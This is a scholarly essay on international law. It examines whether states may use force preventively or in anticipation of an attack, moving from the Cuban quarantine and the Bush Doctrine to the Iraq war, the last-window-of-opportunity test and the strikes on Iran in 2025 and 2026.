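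The Court came closest to addressing preventive war in *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), brought by the Democratic Republic of the Congo against Uganda. Uganda claimed that the Congolese government had consented to the presence of its troops until 11 September 1998, and it pleaded self-defence for its operations from then until 10 July 1999. In paragraph 143 the Court again expressed no view on whether a state may use force against an imminent attack, because neither side had relied on one. But it observed that the security needs listed by Uganda's high command were "essentially preventative". In paragraph 148 it held that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force to "protect perceived security interests" beyond the limits of the article. It added that a state with such concerns could turn to the Security Council.

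Nolte and Randelzhofer describe the remark about preventative needs as *obiter dictum*, a comment not needed to decide the case. A preventive war would still be hard to reconcile with the judgment, because a rival's growing strength is the sort of perceived security interest that the Court said Article 51 does not cover.

### The Cuban quarantine of 1962

In October 1962, the United States had a strong political reason to claim a right of preventive self-defence but chose not to. It had discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered the navy to stop ships carrying weapons to the island. He called this a quarantine because a blockade was traditionally an act of war, but using or threatening force to stop foreign ships on the high seas still needed a legal basis.

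Article 51 was the obvious legal basis for US action in the Cuban missile crisis, but the government's lawyers left it out of the official justification. The missiles gave the Soviet Union a new capability, but nobody had evidence that it was about to fire them. Lubell, looking back, also finds no specific attack that would have supported a claim of self-defence.

Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser at the time, later explained the decision. He accepted that "armed attack" could be read broadly enough to allow some anticipatory response, but he did not think it could cover a threatening deployment of weapons that was unlikely to lead to an attack. If it did, each government would decide for itself when it was threatened, and others would have no standard for criticising its judgement. Moscow could also have used the argument, since the United States had nuclear missiles in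 Turkey, within range of Soviet cities.

The lawyers relied instead on the Organization of American States and its mutual defence treaty, the Rio Treaty of 1947, which allowed collective measures against dangers to the region's peace as well as armed attacks. On 23 October the organisation's council recommended that members take measures, including armed force, to keep the missiles from becoming a threat. Article 52 of the UN Charter permits regional organisations to deal with matters of peace and security.

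This basis also had a weakness, because Article 53 bars regional organisations from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation, which it had not given. American lawyers replied that a recommendation was not enforcement action, because no member had to follow it, and that the Council had debated the quarantine without condemning it. The second point proves little, since the United States could have vetoed a condemnation.

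The 1962 quarantine of Cuba is a poor precedent for preventive self-defence because the American government did not claim that a dangerous build-up of weapons gave it a right to defend itself. It made a much broader claim forty years later, in the Bush Doctrine.

### Where scholars and states stand

Scholarly opinion seems to have moved towards a narrow right of anticipatory self-defence since 1990, when Linnan said his own view was probably a minority position. Wilmshurst (2005), who led a Chatham House study of the subject, described the right as "widely, though not universally, accepted". By 2012, Nolte and Randelzhofer found that prevailing opinion favoured the right, but only if it was at least as narrow as the Caroline test. The balance of opinion is still uncertain. In chapters for the same Oxford handbook, Deeks treated the view that states must wait for an attack as a minority one,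 while Lubell found it difficult to identify a majority on either side.

Much of the commentary on Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 assumed that the narrow right exists. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* stated that, on the prevailing view, a preemptive strike is legal only as anticipatory self-defence. The Israel Democracy Institute's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* found "good reason" to consider force unlawful when the threat is not imminent. An analysis on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, called the operation preventive and unlawful because there was no public evidence that Iran's leaders were committed to a nuclear attack.

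In early 2026 an article in JUSTICE, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, argued that Article 51 lets a state use force before it is attacked if an attack appears reasonably imminent. Oakley went much further that year, arguing for a "last chance" right. Other scholars still reject even the narrow right to act against an imminent attack, and some of them think a small circle of Western states and writers has made it look more accepted than it is.

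Governments are also divided. Britain's Attorney General told Parliament in 2004 that the country had long claimed a right to use force against an imminent attack, but not against a more remote threat. The United States claims a broader right. Deeks found that Australia and Japan have also defended using force before an attack in some cases involving terrorists or weapons of mass destruction. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states that includes India, Indonesia and Iran, objected when a UN panel endorsed even the right to use force against an imminent attack in 2004. Nolte and Randelzhofer report that its members relied on the judgments of the International Court of Justice.

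Reactions to the 2025 strikes divided similarly but are harder to interpret as statements of law. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the United States, Australia, Germany and France explicitly or implicitly supported Israel's claim of self-defence without clarifying the legal basis. The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa, condemned the strikes on Iran as a violation of the Charter. A state can condemn a particular strike and still accept anticipatory self-defence in general. Russia, for example, suggested in 2012 that it might use preemptive force against missile-defence sites in Poland.

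These statements matter because the later practice of states can change how lawyers should read a treaty. Nolte and Randelzhofer hold that a new reading of Article 51 must be generally accepted, and that it is not enough for a few states to assert it while others fail to object. The support of four Western governments for preventive war falls far short of general acceptance. The right to meet an imminent attack has much wider support, but the Non-Aligned Movement's objections make it difficult to say that the parties to the Charter have agreed on it.

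## What did the Bush Doctrine claim, and what was said against it?

In September 2002, a year after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, the Bush administration claimed a right to strike first, which Kennedy's lawyers had declined to claim over Cuba. The claim appeared in chapter V of its National Security Strategy, a policy document that American law requires of each administration. Earlier American governments had also talked of striking first, but Deeks finds that the Bush administration made the claim more clearly and assertively.

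### The argument in seven steps

Chapter V concerns terrorists and "rogue states", a label for governments that, among other things, brutalise their people, sponsor terrorism and seek weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical weapons). The White House's reasoning can be reconstructed roughly as follows.

1. Rogue states and terrorists want weapons of mass destruction, which would let even a weak state or a small group do catastrophic harm to a great power.
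2. The threat of retaliation cannot reliably deter them. Terrorists seek martyrdom and have no country to lose, and the rulers of rogue states gamble with their people's lives.
3. They can hide these weapons, deliver them covertly and use them without warning.
4. International law has long let a state strike first against an imminent attack, and lawyers have usually looked for a visible mobilisation as the sign of one.
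5. An enemy with hidden weapons does not need to mobilise, so a state that waits for a mobilisation may see nothing before the attack itself.
6. The greater the threat, the greater the risk of doing nothing.
7. Governments must therefore adapt the idea of an "imminent threat", and they may act even if they do not know when or where the enemy will attack.

The point about mobilisation is the strongest part of this argument. Al-Qaeda massed no troops before 11 September 2001, so a government watching only for tanks would have missed the attack. That is a reason for governments to look for other signs, such as intercepted orders or a weapon on the move, but it does not justify striking without any sign of an attack.

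The conclusion also blurs uncertainty about when and where an attack will come with uncertainty about whether it will come at all. If the police know that a gang has a bomb and has decided to use it, they can be sure an attack is coming even if they do not know the city or the day. If the gang is still trying to buy explosives, there may never be an attack. Chapter V mentions only uncertainty about time and place, which fits the first case. In his cover letter, however, Bush promised to act against threats "before they are fully formed", which would include the second.

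The White House wrote that traditional deterrence "will not work" against terrorists, but made the weaker claim that it is "less likely to work" against the rulers of rogue states. It linked the two threats by pointing to the overlap between states that sponsor terrorism and states that seek weapons of mass destruction. It feared that a ruler who would never dare to attack the United States himself might give such a weapon to terrorists who would.

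### Could the strategy's own limits rule out a war?

The White House also said that the United States would not use force against every emerging threat, and that no nation should use preemption "as a pretext for aggression". It said the government would weigh the consequences, coordinate with allies, and act only to remove a "specific threat", with measured force and in a just cause.

Most of these limits could not have stopped a war that an American government wanted. The government promised not to use force in every case, but it named no case in which it would hold back. The warning about pretexts would restrain only a government that did not believe its own justification. The government could also coordinate with allies and still go to war without their consent.

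The condition that the threat be specific comes closest to a real limit, since it would rule out attacking a country merely because it was growing stronger. But a weapons programme is specific even if the country that owns it has no plan to use the weapons. O'Hanlon and Rice also complained that the strategy did not distinguish destroying dangerous weapons from overthrowing dangerous governments. If a government decides that another country's ruler is the threat, "measured" force can mean an invasion.

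Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser (no relation to Susan Rice, cited above), suggested tighter limits in a speech on 1 October 2002. She said preemption should come only after other remedies had failed, mainly against grave threats, and that "the risks of waiting must far outweigh the risks of action". The word "far" could rule out a war, because a government would have to wait if the risks were evenly balanced, but the same government would be judging those risks.

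### What its defenders added

Before the strategy came out, the Pentagon's general counsel, William Haynes, had proposed a stricter test. His memo of 2 August 2002, filed with his *Legal Distinction Between Preemption, Preventive Self-Defense, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2002), listed four conditions for using force. A state must reasonably believe that it will suffer an attack by terrorists or with weapons of mass destruction. It must have tried non-military remedies without success, and it must wait until more delay would "unreasonably increase the chances of significant harm". The force it uses must be proportionate to the threat.

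This test requires a reasonable belief that an attack will come, even if it is not near. A rival's capability alone would not be enough. Chapter V did not make any of the four conditions a requirement.

A week after the strategy came out, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked Haynes whether there was a legal difference between preemption, preventive self-defence and anticipatory self-defence. Haynes replied that international law recognises none, because all three terms refer to force against an imminent threat. He also held that a threat need not be as imminent if the attack is more likely and the harm would be greater, so his defence of early force depends on how broadly "imminent" can be interpreted.

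Haynes's evidence of state practice was thin. He listed five cases, all American, but customary law depends on the practice of many states. One was the Cuban quarantine, for which Kennedy's lawyers had chosen not to plead self-defence. Another was the 1998 missile attack on Afghanistan, which was a response to the bombing of two American embassies and so is poor evidence for a right to strike first.

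The law professor Michael Glennon defended early action by appealing to the bargain behind the UN Charter. Glennon explains in *Preempting Terrorism* that the drafters expected states to have less need of anticipatory defence because the Security Council would deal with threats using its own forces, which it never received. On this account, states have a fair complaint, since they gave up a right in exchange for protection that did not arrive. But the history does not establish which rule should replace the bargain, and an unlimited right to strike early is only one option.

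In *On the Necessity of Pre-emption* (2003), Abraham Sofaer, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argued that Webster's strict formula protects a country that is not responsible for the danger, and that a government that shelters or arms attackers has a weaker claim to that protection. In such cases, he would consider how grave and how likely the threat is, whether alternatives have run out, and whether force would be consistent with the Charter's purposes. This argument fits Afghanistan in 2001, where the Taliban were sheltering al-Qaeda, but it fits Iraq less well. Record (2003), in *The Bush Doctrine and War with Iraq*, noted that the administration had presented no evidence linking Saddam Hussein to the attacks of 2001.

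In a 2003 article, John Yoo argued that imminence should depend on the probability of an attack, the size of the harm and whether the window of opportunity is closing, as well as on timing. His approach turned the loose claim that greater threats justify earlier action into something like a calculation of expected harm. Yoo was a lawyer in the Justice Department office that issued *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law* (2002), an opinion that force against Iraq would be lawful either under Security Council authority or as anticipatory self-defence.

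Two State Department lawyers defended the Iraq war on narrower ground. Taft and Buchwald (2003), in *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law*, wrote that one state may not strike another merely because the other "might someday develop an ability and desire to attack it", but that few people would object to bombing an enemy's weapons programme in the middle of a war. They argued that the legality of cases between these two depends on the facts, and they placed Iraq close to the wartime case because it had invaded Kuwait in 1990 and then broken the ceasefire terms.

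This is the best legal defence of the five, because it starts from an actual armed attack. But it gives the Bush Doctrine little support, because if the 2003 invasion was lawful due to an earlier war, it is no precedent for attacking a country that has not started one.

### The objection from existing law

Britain, America's closest ally in the war, did not accept the doctrine as law. On 7 March 2003 its attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, gave Tony Blair advice that remained secret until 2005. He accepted that a state may use force against an imminent attack, and that what counts as imminent may differ when the danger comes from terrorists or nuclear weapons, but he still required some degree of imminence. He understood the American doctrine to claim a broader right to use force, and told Blair that international law did not recognise it. Goldsmith had given the same answer about Iraq in 2002,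 when, according to The Independent, he found no justification in "self-defence against an imminent threat".

His view carries weight because his government wanted a legal basis for war. Academic critics, including Murswiek in *The American Strategy of Preemptive War and International Law*, also concluded that a unilateral preemptive war would be illegal.

Some supporters of American policy conceded the illegality but tried to play it down. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Illegal?* (2003) agreed that the attack on Iraq was formally illegal, but added that an act of doubtful legality can be a means of changing the law. Customary law does sometimes change this way, but only if other states accept the new practice. The US could therefore propose a new right in 2002 but could not create one alone.

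### Who else could claim the right?

Within a week of the strategy's publication, Senator John Kerry objected that "if it applies for us, it applies for other nations too" (Kucia 2002, *Counterproliferation at Core of New Security Strategy*). UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan made the same objection to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003, warning that a right to act early against hidden or unfinished weapons could set precedents for more unilateral and lawless wars, with or without good reason. He also told critics of unilateral action that they had to address the fears behind it.

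India was the clearest example of another country that could use the doctrine's reasoning. It had come close to attacking Pakistan in the spring of 2002, and Jaswant Singh, its finance minister and a former foreign minister, welcomed the new American emphasis on preemption. India could say that Pakistan had nuclear weapons and helped terrorists, which is nearly word for word what the Bush administration said about rogue states. Russia was threatening Georgia on similar grounds, accusing it of harbouring Chechen militants.

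O'Hanlon and Rice conceded that no country would go to war just because the US had supplied a justification. But in a crisis like the one in Kashmir, the precedent gives the side that favours war another argument and makes it harder for American diplomats to urge patience. Washington also could not reserve the right to strike first for itself. Taft and Buchwald called the preemptive use of force in self-defence "the right of each state".

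### Could threats of retaliation still deter?

In early 2000, Condoleezza Rice argued that rogue states could be deterred. If they acquired weapons of mass destruction, she wrote in *Foreign Affairs*, the weapons would be "unusable because any attempt to use them will bring national obliteration". The administration still seemed to believe this in 2002, since it reportedly warned Saddam Hussein that he faced annihilation if he used such weapons. Record observed that nobody makes such a threat without some confidence that it will work.

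Saddam's past conduct supported the same conclusion. He had possessed chemical and biological weapons for years without, as far as anyone knew, passing any to al-Qaeda. Giving it such weapons would have made his survival depend on a group he did not control. During the 1991 Gulf War, he ordered his missile crews in advance to fire chemical and biological warheads at Tel Aviv if enemy troops marched on Baghdad. Record therefore feared that an invasion to prevent such an attack might be the only thing that would provoke one.

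Decades before the Bush Doctrine, in 1963–64, the US considered and rejected air strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities (Brookings 2016). China later acquired nuclear weapons and has not used them.

Defenders of the doctrine replied that an attacker with these weapons may be hard to identify and punish. *A New National Security Strategy in an Age of Terrorists, Tyrants* (Korb, 2003) includes this point in its account of their case, which it sets out alongside two rival policies. Spencer (2002), in *The New National Security Strategy*, pointed out that the Taliban could have expected American retaliation in 2001 but were not deterred. He also thought that a credible threat of preemption might persuade governments not to seek the weapons. But that threat only works on a ruler who believes he will be left alone if he gives them up.

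Saddam might also have used a nuclear weapon as a deterrent without firing it. O'Hanlon and Rice worried that he could seize Kuwaiti oil fields, believing the bomb would protect him from an invasion. That was a serious reason to stop him from getting one, but it was a different danger from a surprise attack on the United States.

The deterrence objection holds for states but not for al-Qaeda. O'Hanlon and Rice accepted that a known terrorist group's past attacks and declared aims can substitute for evidence of its next attack. The administration was wrong to extend this sound argument about terrorists to governments, which can be deterred because they have a great deal to lose.

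### The missing threshold

Chapter V does not state how probable an attack must be, or how strong the evidence, before a state may strike. Its only guidance is that a larger threat strengthens the case for striking. In practice, this allowed officials to treat gaps in the evidence as a reason to act. In September 2002, Rice said on television that the US should not wait for conclusive proof of Iraq's nuclear ambitions, because "we don't want the smoking gun to become a mushroom cloud". Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage argued that Iraq's drive to possess such weapons made their use inevitable. He was inferring intent from capability, and that reasoning would make any hostile state with an advanced weapon a lawful target.

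Taft and Buchwald answer that nobody can be for or against preemption in the abstract, because each case depends on its facts. That is reasonable advice for a judge who will hear both sides, but less reassuring when the government planning the attack is the only judge. A government can set a standard of proof before it knows the facts. *Shaping an Obama Doctrine of Preemptive Force* (2011) proposed one, under which a president would need clear and convincing evidence that the enemy will attack unless the US acts first.

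### The answer of the UN panel

After his 2003 speech, Annan appointed a panel of sixteen former officials and diplomats, among them Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush. In *A More Secure World*, published in December 2004, the panel said that a state may act alone against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the force is proportionate. If the threat is real but not imminent, the panel said, the state must take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force.

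The panel also argued that if the Council refuses to authorize force against a threat that is not imminent, there is by definition still time for negotiation, deterrence and containment, and for asking the Council again later. It added that if one state had the right to act without the Council's approval, every state would have it.

The words "by definition" obscure the weakness in this answer. The United States argued that a government might never learn when a hidden weapon was about to be used, so a threat could go from distant to fatal without anyone noticing. The panel replied only indirectly, by judging that a general licence for preventive war would be more dangerous. It also offered the Council five criteria for authorising force: the seriousness of the threat, a proper purpose, last resort, proportional means, and a reasonable chance that force would do more good than harm. A permanent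 member could still veto action that met all five.

Annan endorsed both halves of the panel's answer in March 2005. The Non-Aligned Movement rejected the first half, while the United States continued to claim a wider right. At the World Summit that September, governments agreed only on a statement both camps could accept, that the Charter's existing provisions were sufficient to address the full range of threats. The summit's final document mentions neither anticipatory self-defence nor the panel's five criteria.

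### The legal case for invading Iraq

Many people remember the invasion of March 2003 as the Bush Doctrine in action, but the formal legal case rested mainly on Security Council resolutions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and the Preemptive Use of Force Against Iraq*, Britain and the United States both relied on resolutions from 1990 and 1991, and Bush claimed self-defence in addition. The governments reasoned in three stages:

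- Resolution 678 of November 1990 authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the region.
- Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the terms of the ceasefire, including Iraq's disarmament. On the British and American view it suspended the authority to use force without ending it.
- Resolution 1441 of November 2002 found Iraq in breach of those terms and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq failed to take it, so the old authority revived.

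The argument had some basis. Taft and Buchwald recall that in 1993 France joined air strikes on Iraq that rested on the same reasoning. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council early in 2003 that Iraq had still not genuinely accepted disarmament. The dispute was about who could decide whether Iraq's breach was serious enough for war. Most Council members thought the decision belonged to the Council, and during the drafting of Resolution 1441 France had objected to wording that might let the US declare war by itself.

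Goldsmith hesitated over this for weeks. On 7 March he advised that a second resolution would be the safest course. He wrote that the language of Resolution 1441 "leaves the position unclear" (reproduced in JURIST's *Iraq war legal advice*, 2005), and he said only that there was a "reasonable case" for revival. By 13 March he had decided that the "better view" was that the war would be lawful, according to *Advice on the legal basis for military action*, a section of the British Iraq Inquiry's report. On 17 March he gave Parliament that conclusion without mentioning his doubts.

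The war's legality therefore does not settle whether the doctrine was sound. A lawyer can accept the revival argument but reject preventive self-defence, as Goldsmith did. Before the war, O'Hanlon and Rice had similarly written that the resolutions on Iraq made a broader doctrine of preemption unnecessary. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

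### What later American strategies kept

The Bush administration repeated the doctrine's main claim in its second National Security Strategy, published in March 2006. It again refused to rule out using force before an attack, even if the time and place of the attack were uncertain, and wrote that the role of preemption in American strategy had not changed.

Barack Obama's 2010 National Security Strategy dropped the Bush Doctrine's claim. His administration promised to exhaust other options before war whenever it could and to respect the standards that govern the use of force, but it reserved a right to act alone. The 2015, 2017 and 2022 strategies did not restore the claim, even though Donald Trump, who issued the 2017 strategy, had no general objection to acting alone. In 2022, Joe Biden's administration described force as a last resort.

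Lawyers still disagree about how much of the doctrine Obama gave up. In 2016 Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, defended a flexible understanding of imminence in a speech on the war against Islamic State. The Harvard professor Jack Goldsmith thought this differed from the Bush position in name only. The British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem disagreed, and an analysis in Just Security also found at least one very significant difference.

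Trump's second administration published its National Security Strategy in December 2025. It stated a preference for non-intervention, set a high bar for exceptions, and claimed no general right to strike first. It also described the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites that June as a success.

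## Can an attack be imminent when it is not near in time?

The Bush administration proposed adapting the idea of imminence to hidden weapons, but it did not say what a government should look for in place of an army on the move. In 2003 the law professor Michael Schmitt argued that an attack is imminent if the attacker has the intent and the capability to carry it out and the victim has one last chance to stop it, which lawyers call the last window of opportunity. Under this test, the attack itself may be months or years away.

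### Why opportunity might matter more than time

When an attack required a large army, the last chance to stop it usually came shortly before it began. A government could keep negotiating while the troops gathered and still bomb them just before they invaded. A rule based on time and a rule based on opportunity therefore led to much the same result.

When weapons are concealed, the two rules can lead to different results. Suppose a group in a lawless region abroad plans to bomb a city. Its members meet once, in a house that the target government is watching, and then scatter until the day of the attack. The meeting is the government's last chance to stop them, even if the attack is three months away. If the law requires the government to wait until the attack is near, it will have no way to use its right to defend itself.

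Schmitt repeated his 2003 argument in a Lieber Institute article on Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran. He thought it "absurd" that a state able to defend itself by striking first should have to take the first hit. But under his original conditions, the attack had to be "almost certainly going to occur", and the attacker had to have "irrevocably committed itself" to it. If any condition was missing, the strike was preventive, and illegal without the Security Council's permission.

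The argument is strongest when nobody knows the date of the attack. If a group has decided to strike and could do so tomorrow, the attack may well be near, even though the government cannot prove it. The argument is weaker when the government knows that an attack is at least two years away. It then has plenty of warning, but it may be unable to use force later. Schmitt's test covers both situations, although the lack of warning is a reason to relax the rule only in the first.

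A 1997 judgment of the International Court of Justice gives the test some support. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube and argued that the works endangered the environment. The Court equated imminence with immediacy, but added that a peril far in the future might count as imminent if it was already "certain and inevitable". Lubell points out that the case did not concern the use of force, and that scientific standards apply to environmental threats, whereas a government expecting an attack has to guess another government's intentions. Few predictions about what a rival's leaders will do in two years could meet the Court's standard.

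### The official versions

The US government adopted a version of the idea for its campaign against al-Qaeda. Attorney General Eric Holder said in 2012 that officials deciding whether a person posed an imminent threat could consider the "relevant window of opportunity to act". He said the president did not have to wait for "some theoretical end-stage of planning", when the time, place and manner of an attack became clear.

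The Justice Department's white paper on targeted killing, which leaked in 2013, applied this approach to American citizens who had become senior al-Qaeda leaders abroad. The government did not need clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. If a leader had recently been involved in plotting attacks, officials could treat him as an imminent threat unless there was evidence that he had stopped. A senior official also had to find that capturing him was not feasible, and the operation had to comply with the laws of war.

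The white paper dropped two of Webster's conditions, that the necessity be "instant" and that there be "no moment for deliberation", since officials could study a man for months before killing him. It partly kept "no choice of means" in its condition about capture, and it replaced Webster's ban on excessive force with the laws of war. The burden of proof changed more: Webster expected Britain to prove its case to the country it had wronged, but the white paper let an official of the government planning the killing decide whether the threat was imminent.

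Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles in 2012 on self-defence against armed groups. The law professor Nicholas Tsagourias quotes the eighth, on imminence, in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025). (Articles of War is the Lieber Institute's blog.) Bethlehem lists five factors:

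- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- the likely scale of the attack and of the harm if nobody prevents it
- the likelihood of other chances to act effectively in self-defence with less harm to bystanders.

A government does not need to know where an attack will happen or exactly what form it will take, as long as it has "a reasonable and objective basis" for thinking that an attack is imminent.

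Webster required all of his conditions to be met, whereas Bethlehem gives his factors no fixed weights. Immediacy is now one consideration among several, so a government could argue that an attack distant in time is imminent because it would be very large. Bethlehem drops "no moment for deliberation" and replaces "overwhelming" with the scale of the harm. His fifth factor resembles "no choice of means", but it compares striking now with striking later. The separate requirement of necessity covers whether talks might succeed. Bethlehem keeps part of Webster's burden of proof by requiring an objective basis.

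The earlier list of factors in the Chatham House study that Wilmshurst led included the risk of "making a wrong assessment of the danger", which Bethlehem's list omits. It also distinguished between an enemy that has weapons of mass destruction and one that has only materials or parts for them. Both points would count against bombing an unfinished weapon.

Jeremy Wright, Britain's Attorney General, adopted Bethlehem's factors in a January 2017 speech, and so dropped the same parts of Webster's test. But he also kept the position a predecessor had given Parliament in 2004, that a state may not strike first against a more remote threat. The two positions are consistent only if "remote" means something other than far off in time, such as unlikely or unformed. Tsagourias counts Australia as a third government that has accepted this approach to imminence.

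Holder, the white paper and Bethlehem all dealt with armed groups, and mainly with people who had already joined a campaign of attacks. Those people's record was good evidence that they would attack again. A government that applies the same factors to a state building its first nuclear weapon has no such record.

### One case under three tests

Suppose a state learns that a hostile neighbour will move its weapons programme into a mountain in six weeks. The state's bombs can destroy the workshops now but could not reach them after the move. The weapon would be ready to use in two years. The neighbour's leaders often say they want the state to disappear, but there is no evidence that they have decided to attack it.

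| Test | May the government strike before the move? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Strict time | No | The attack is two years away |
| Last window | No | Nobody has shown that the neighbour has decided to attack |
| Bush Doctrine | Yes | A hostile regime is building a catastrophic weapon |

Now suppose that spies obtain the record of a meeting where the neighbour's leaders decided to use the weapon as soon as it was ready. If "imminent" strictly means near in time, the strike is still unlawful, because the government has two years to try something else. Under the Bush Doctrine, the government could already strike without the record. Under the last-window test, the record could make the strike lawful.

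The government would still have to spend most of the six weeks looking for an alternative to striking. If it struck on the first day, it would be acting before its last chance to do so. It would also need to show that the leaders' decision was irrevocable, even though a cabinet may well change its mind over two years.

The neighbour also has no weapon yet. In a 2022 article on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Schmitt listed the "capability to mount an armed attack" among the essential elements of the last-window test. By that wording, the strike is unlawful even with the record of the meeting. Völkerrechtsblog describes a version of the test in which the weapon need not exist yet, but the enemy's leaders must have irrevocably committed themselves to attacking once they have it. This is more coherent than waiting for the weapon to exist, because by then it may be inside the mountain. But the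 case for war then depends almost entirely on proof of what the leaders have decided.

### The dispute of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, while Iran was still negotiating with the United States. Articles of War's *Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy* notes that nobody doubted a nuclear missile attack by Iran would be an armed attack. Lawyers disagreed about whether Israel could act so long before such an attack.

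Schmitt concluded that the strike failed the traditional test of nearness in time. Under the last-window test, he found a "colorable", or legally plausible, argument on each side. The argument for Israel needed a "somewhat liberal interpretation" of each condition. On capability, he suggested that it might be enough that Iran was likely to acquire a nuclear weapon in the near term, especially if it could then put the weapon beyond reach. On whether the strike was Israel's last opportunity to act, he acknowledged that American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet two days after it.

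Tsagourias was more confident, and thought the strike was lawful whether imminence was judged by time or by wider circumstances. He relied on an April statement by the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency that Iran was "a matter of months, not years" from a weapon, and on Iran's past attacks, its support for armed groups and its leaders' threats. He argued that a state cannot usefully defend itself after a nuclear strike, so it has to act beforehand.

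His argument about time is the weaker of the two because the agency estimated when Iran could have a weapon, not when it would use one. Both men also cite the 1996 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice declined to rule out a state's use of nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival was at stake. That opinion was about which weapons a state may use to defend itself, so it gives little guidance on how early self-defence may begin.

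Kevin Jon Heller, another law professor, answered both of them in *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law*, published on Opinio Juris. He counted at most four states that had claimed such a right: Britain, the United States, Australia and, after its attack, Israel. Tsagourias had argued that the British, American and Australian views should not be dismissed merely because other states had not stated theirs. Heller replied that most of them had. The 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement declared in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted".

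Heller's count somewhat overstates the opposition. The declaration condemns pre-emptive attack and any reinterpretation of Article 51 in general terms, but doesn't discuss the last window. It is also a joint text, and in 2002 a minister from India, a member of the movement, welcomed the American emphasis on preemption. Even so, the last-window test is far from generally accepted.

In *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025), Schmitt conceded that the test reinterprets the right of self-defence, but defended this as "interpretive adaptation" to unforeseen circumstances. He compared it to the way some governments now treat a cyber operation with nationwide economic effects as an armed attack, although states had earlier rejected economic harm as a use of force. He argued that a state may adapt a rule in this way if it acts in good faith, respects the rule's purpose and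 avoids a manifestly absurd result.

These conditions would exclude a dishonest or ridiculous claim, but they do not explain why other states must accept an honest one. Schmitt was not surprised that the states most likely to face a catastrophic attack were the ones adapting the rule. But the states most likely to be bombed under the new reading have just as strong an interest in how the rule is interpreted.

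Heller also argued that the test should not become law, and his best evidence was the change in Schmitt's wording. In 2022 Schmitt had required a capability to attack, but in 2025 he was willing to accept one that Iran might soon acquire. Heller asked whether "near-term" meant a week, a month or a year, and how likely the acquisition had to be. He also asked whether a state with few bombs able to reach buried targets could lawfully strike the same weapons programme earlier than the United States, which has many.

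Heller accepted that the strictest reading of Article 51 may be too narrow as a policy in an age of hypersonic missiles, but he wanted any wider right of self-defence to be limited to attacks that are near in time.

Within hours of Israel's attack on Iran, Marko Milanovic, a law professor at Reading, wrote that it was "almost certainly illegal" on the known facts, Middle East Eye reported. He argued that nobody had produced evidence that Iran intended to carry out an imminent attack, according to a summary by the law scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany in Just Security.

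After Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026, Milanovic described two senses of imminence in Middle East Eye's *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?* (2026). In the temporal sense, an attack is imminent if it is about to happen. In the causal sense, which is the last-window test, it is imminent if the attacker has the intent and capability to attack and this is the last chance to prevent it. Milanovic held that the 2026 strikes failed in either sense, since nobody had proved that Iran's leaders would use a nuclear weapon against Israel or the United States. His objection would therefore stand even if Heller lost the argument about whether the test is law.

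### How sure must a government be?

A supporter of the test can reply that no government has complete proof of what its enemy will do. Lubell agrees that certainty about a future attack is impossible, since leaders can cancel an order at the last moment.

A government can make two kinds of mistake. It can attack a state that would not have attacked it (a false positive), or wait and suffer an attack that it could have stopped (a false negative). If it demands less evidence before striking, it will make fewer false negatives but more false positives. Lubell observes that leaders may prefer false positives out of self-interest, because most of the people killed will be across the border.

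He accepts that the size of the danger may affect how sure a government has to be. In his example, a state might strike against a conventional attack only when it is 95 per cent certain, but against a nuclear attack when it is 80 per cent certain. If its estimates are accurate, a state that acts at exactly those levels will be wrong one time in 20 in the conventional case and one time in five in the nuclear case.

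Schmitt likewise tolerates more uncertainty when the possible harm is catastrophic, but he applies this to the enemy's capability as well as its intentions. Lubell would lower only the required likelihood of an attack, and the government would still have to identify a specific attack rather than rely on a general fear of what an enemy might do with a weapon.

Lubell also explains why the distinction is harder to maintain when the expected attack is further in the future. More can happen to prevent the attack, so the prediction is less reliable, and the government finds it harder to say which attack it is trying to stop.

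### Can a weapon or a speech prove a decision to attack?

The last-window test differs from the Bush Doctrine mainly because it requires that the adversary has decided to attack. How much the two differ therefore depends on what counts as evidence of that decision.

Schmitt argued that Israel could reasonably infer that Iran intended to destroy it. He wrote that if a country's leaders repeatedly call for another country's destruction and appear to be acquiring the means to bring it about, it is "not unreasonable" to conclude that they will carry out the threat. If their intent is in doubt, he argued, the side making the threats should bear the risk of being misunderstood. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania also relied on Iranian leaders' vows to destroy Israel.

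Speeches are some evidence of intent, and a government would be foolish to ignore them. But Adil Haque remarks in *Indefensible* (Just Security, 2025) that humanity would not have survived the Cold War if vile statements could justify force. He adds that Iran's supreme leader had also said for years that his country did not want nuclear weapons. Iran had a strong reason not to attack, since Israel has dozens of nuclear weapons and would retaliate. Schmitt's point about risk is fair to the leaders who make the threats, since they could always withdraw them, but less fair to the people living near the targets, who may have had no say in the speeches.

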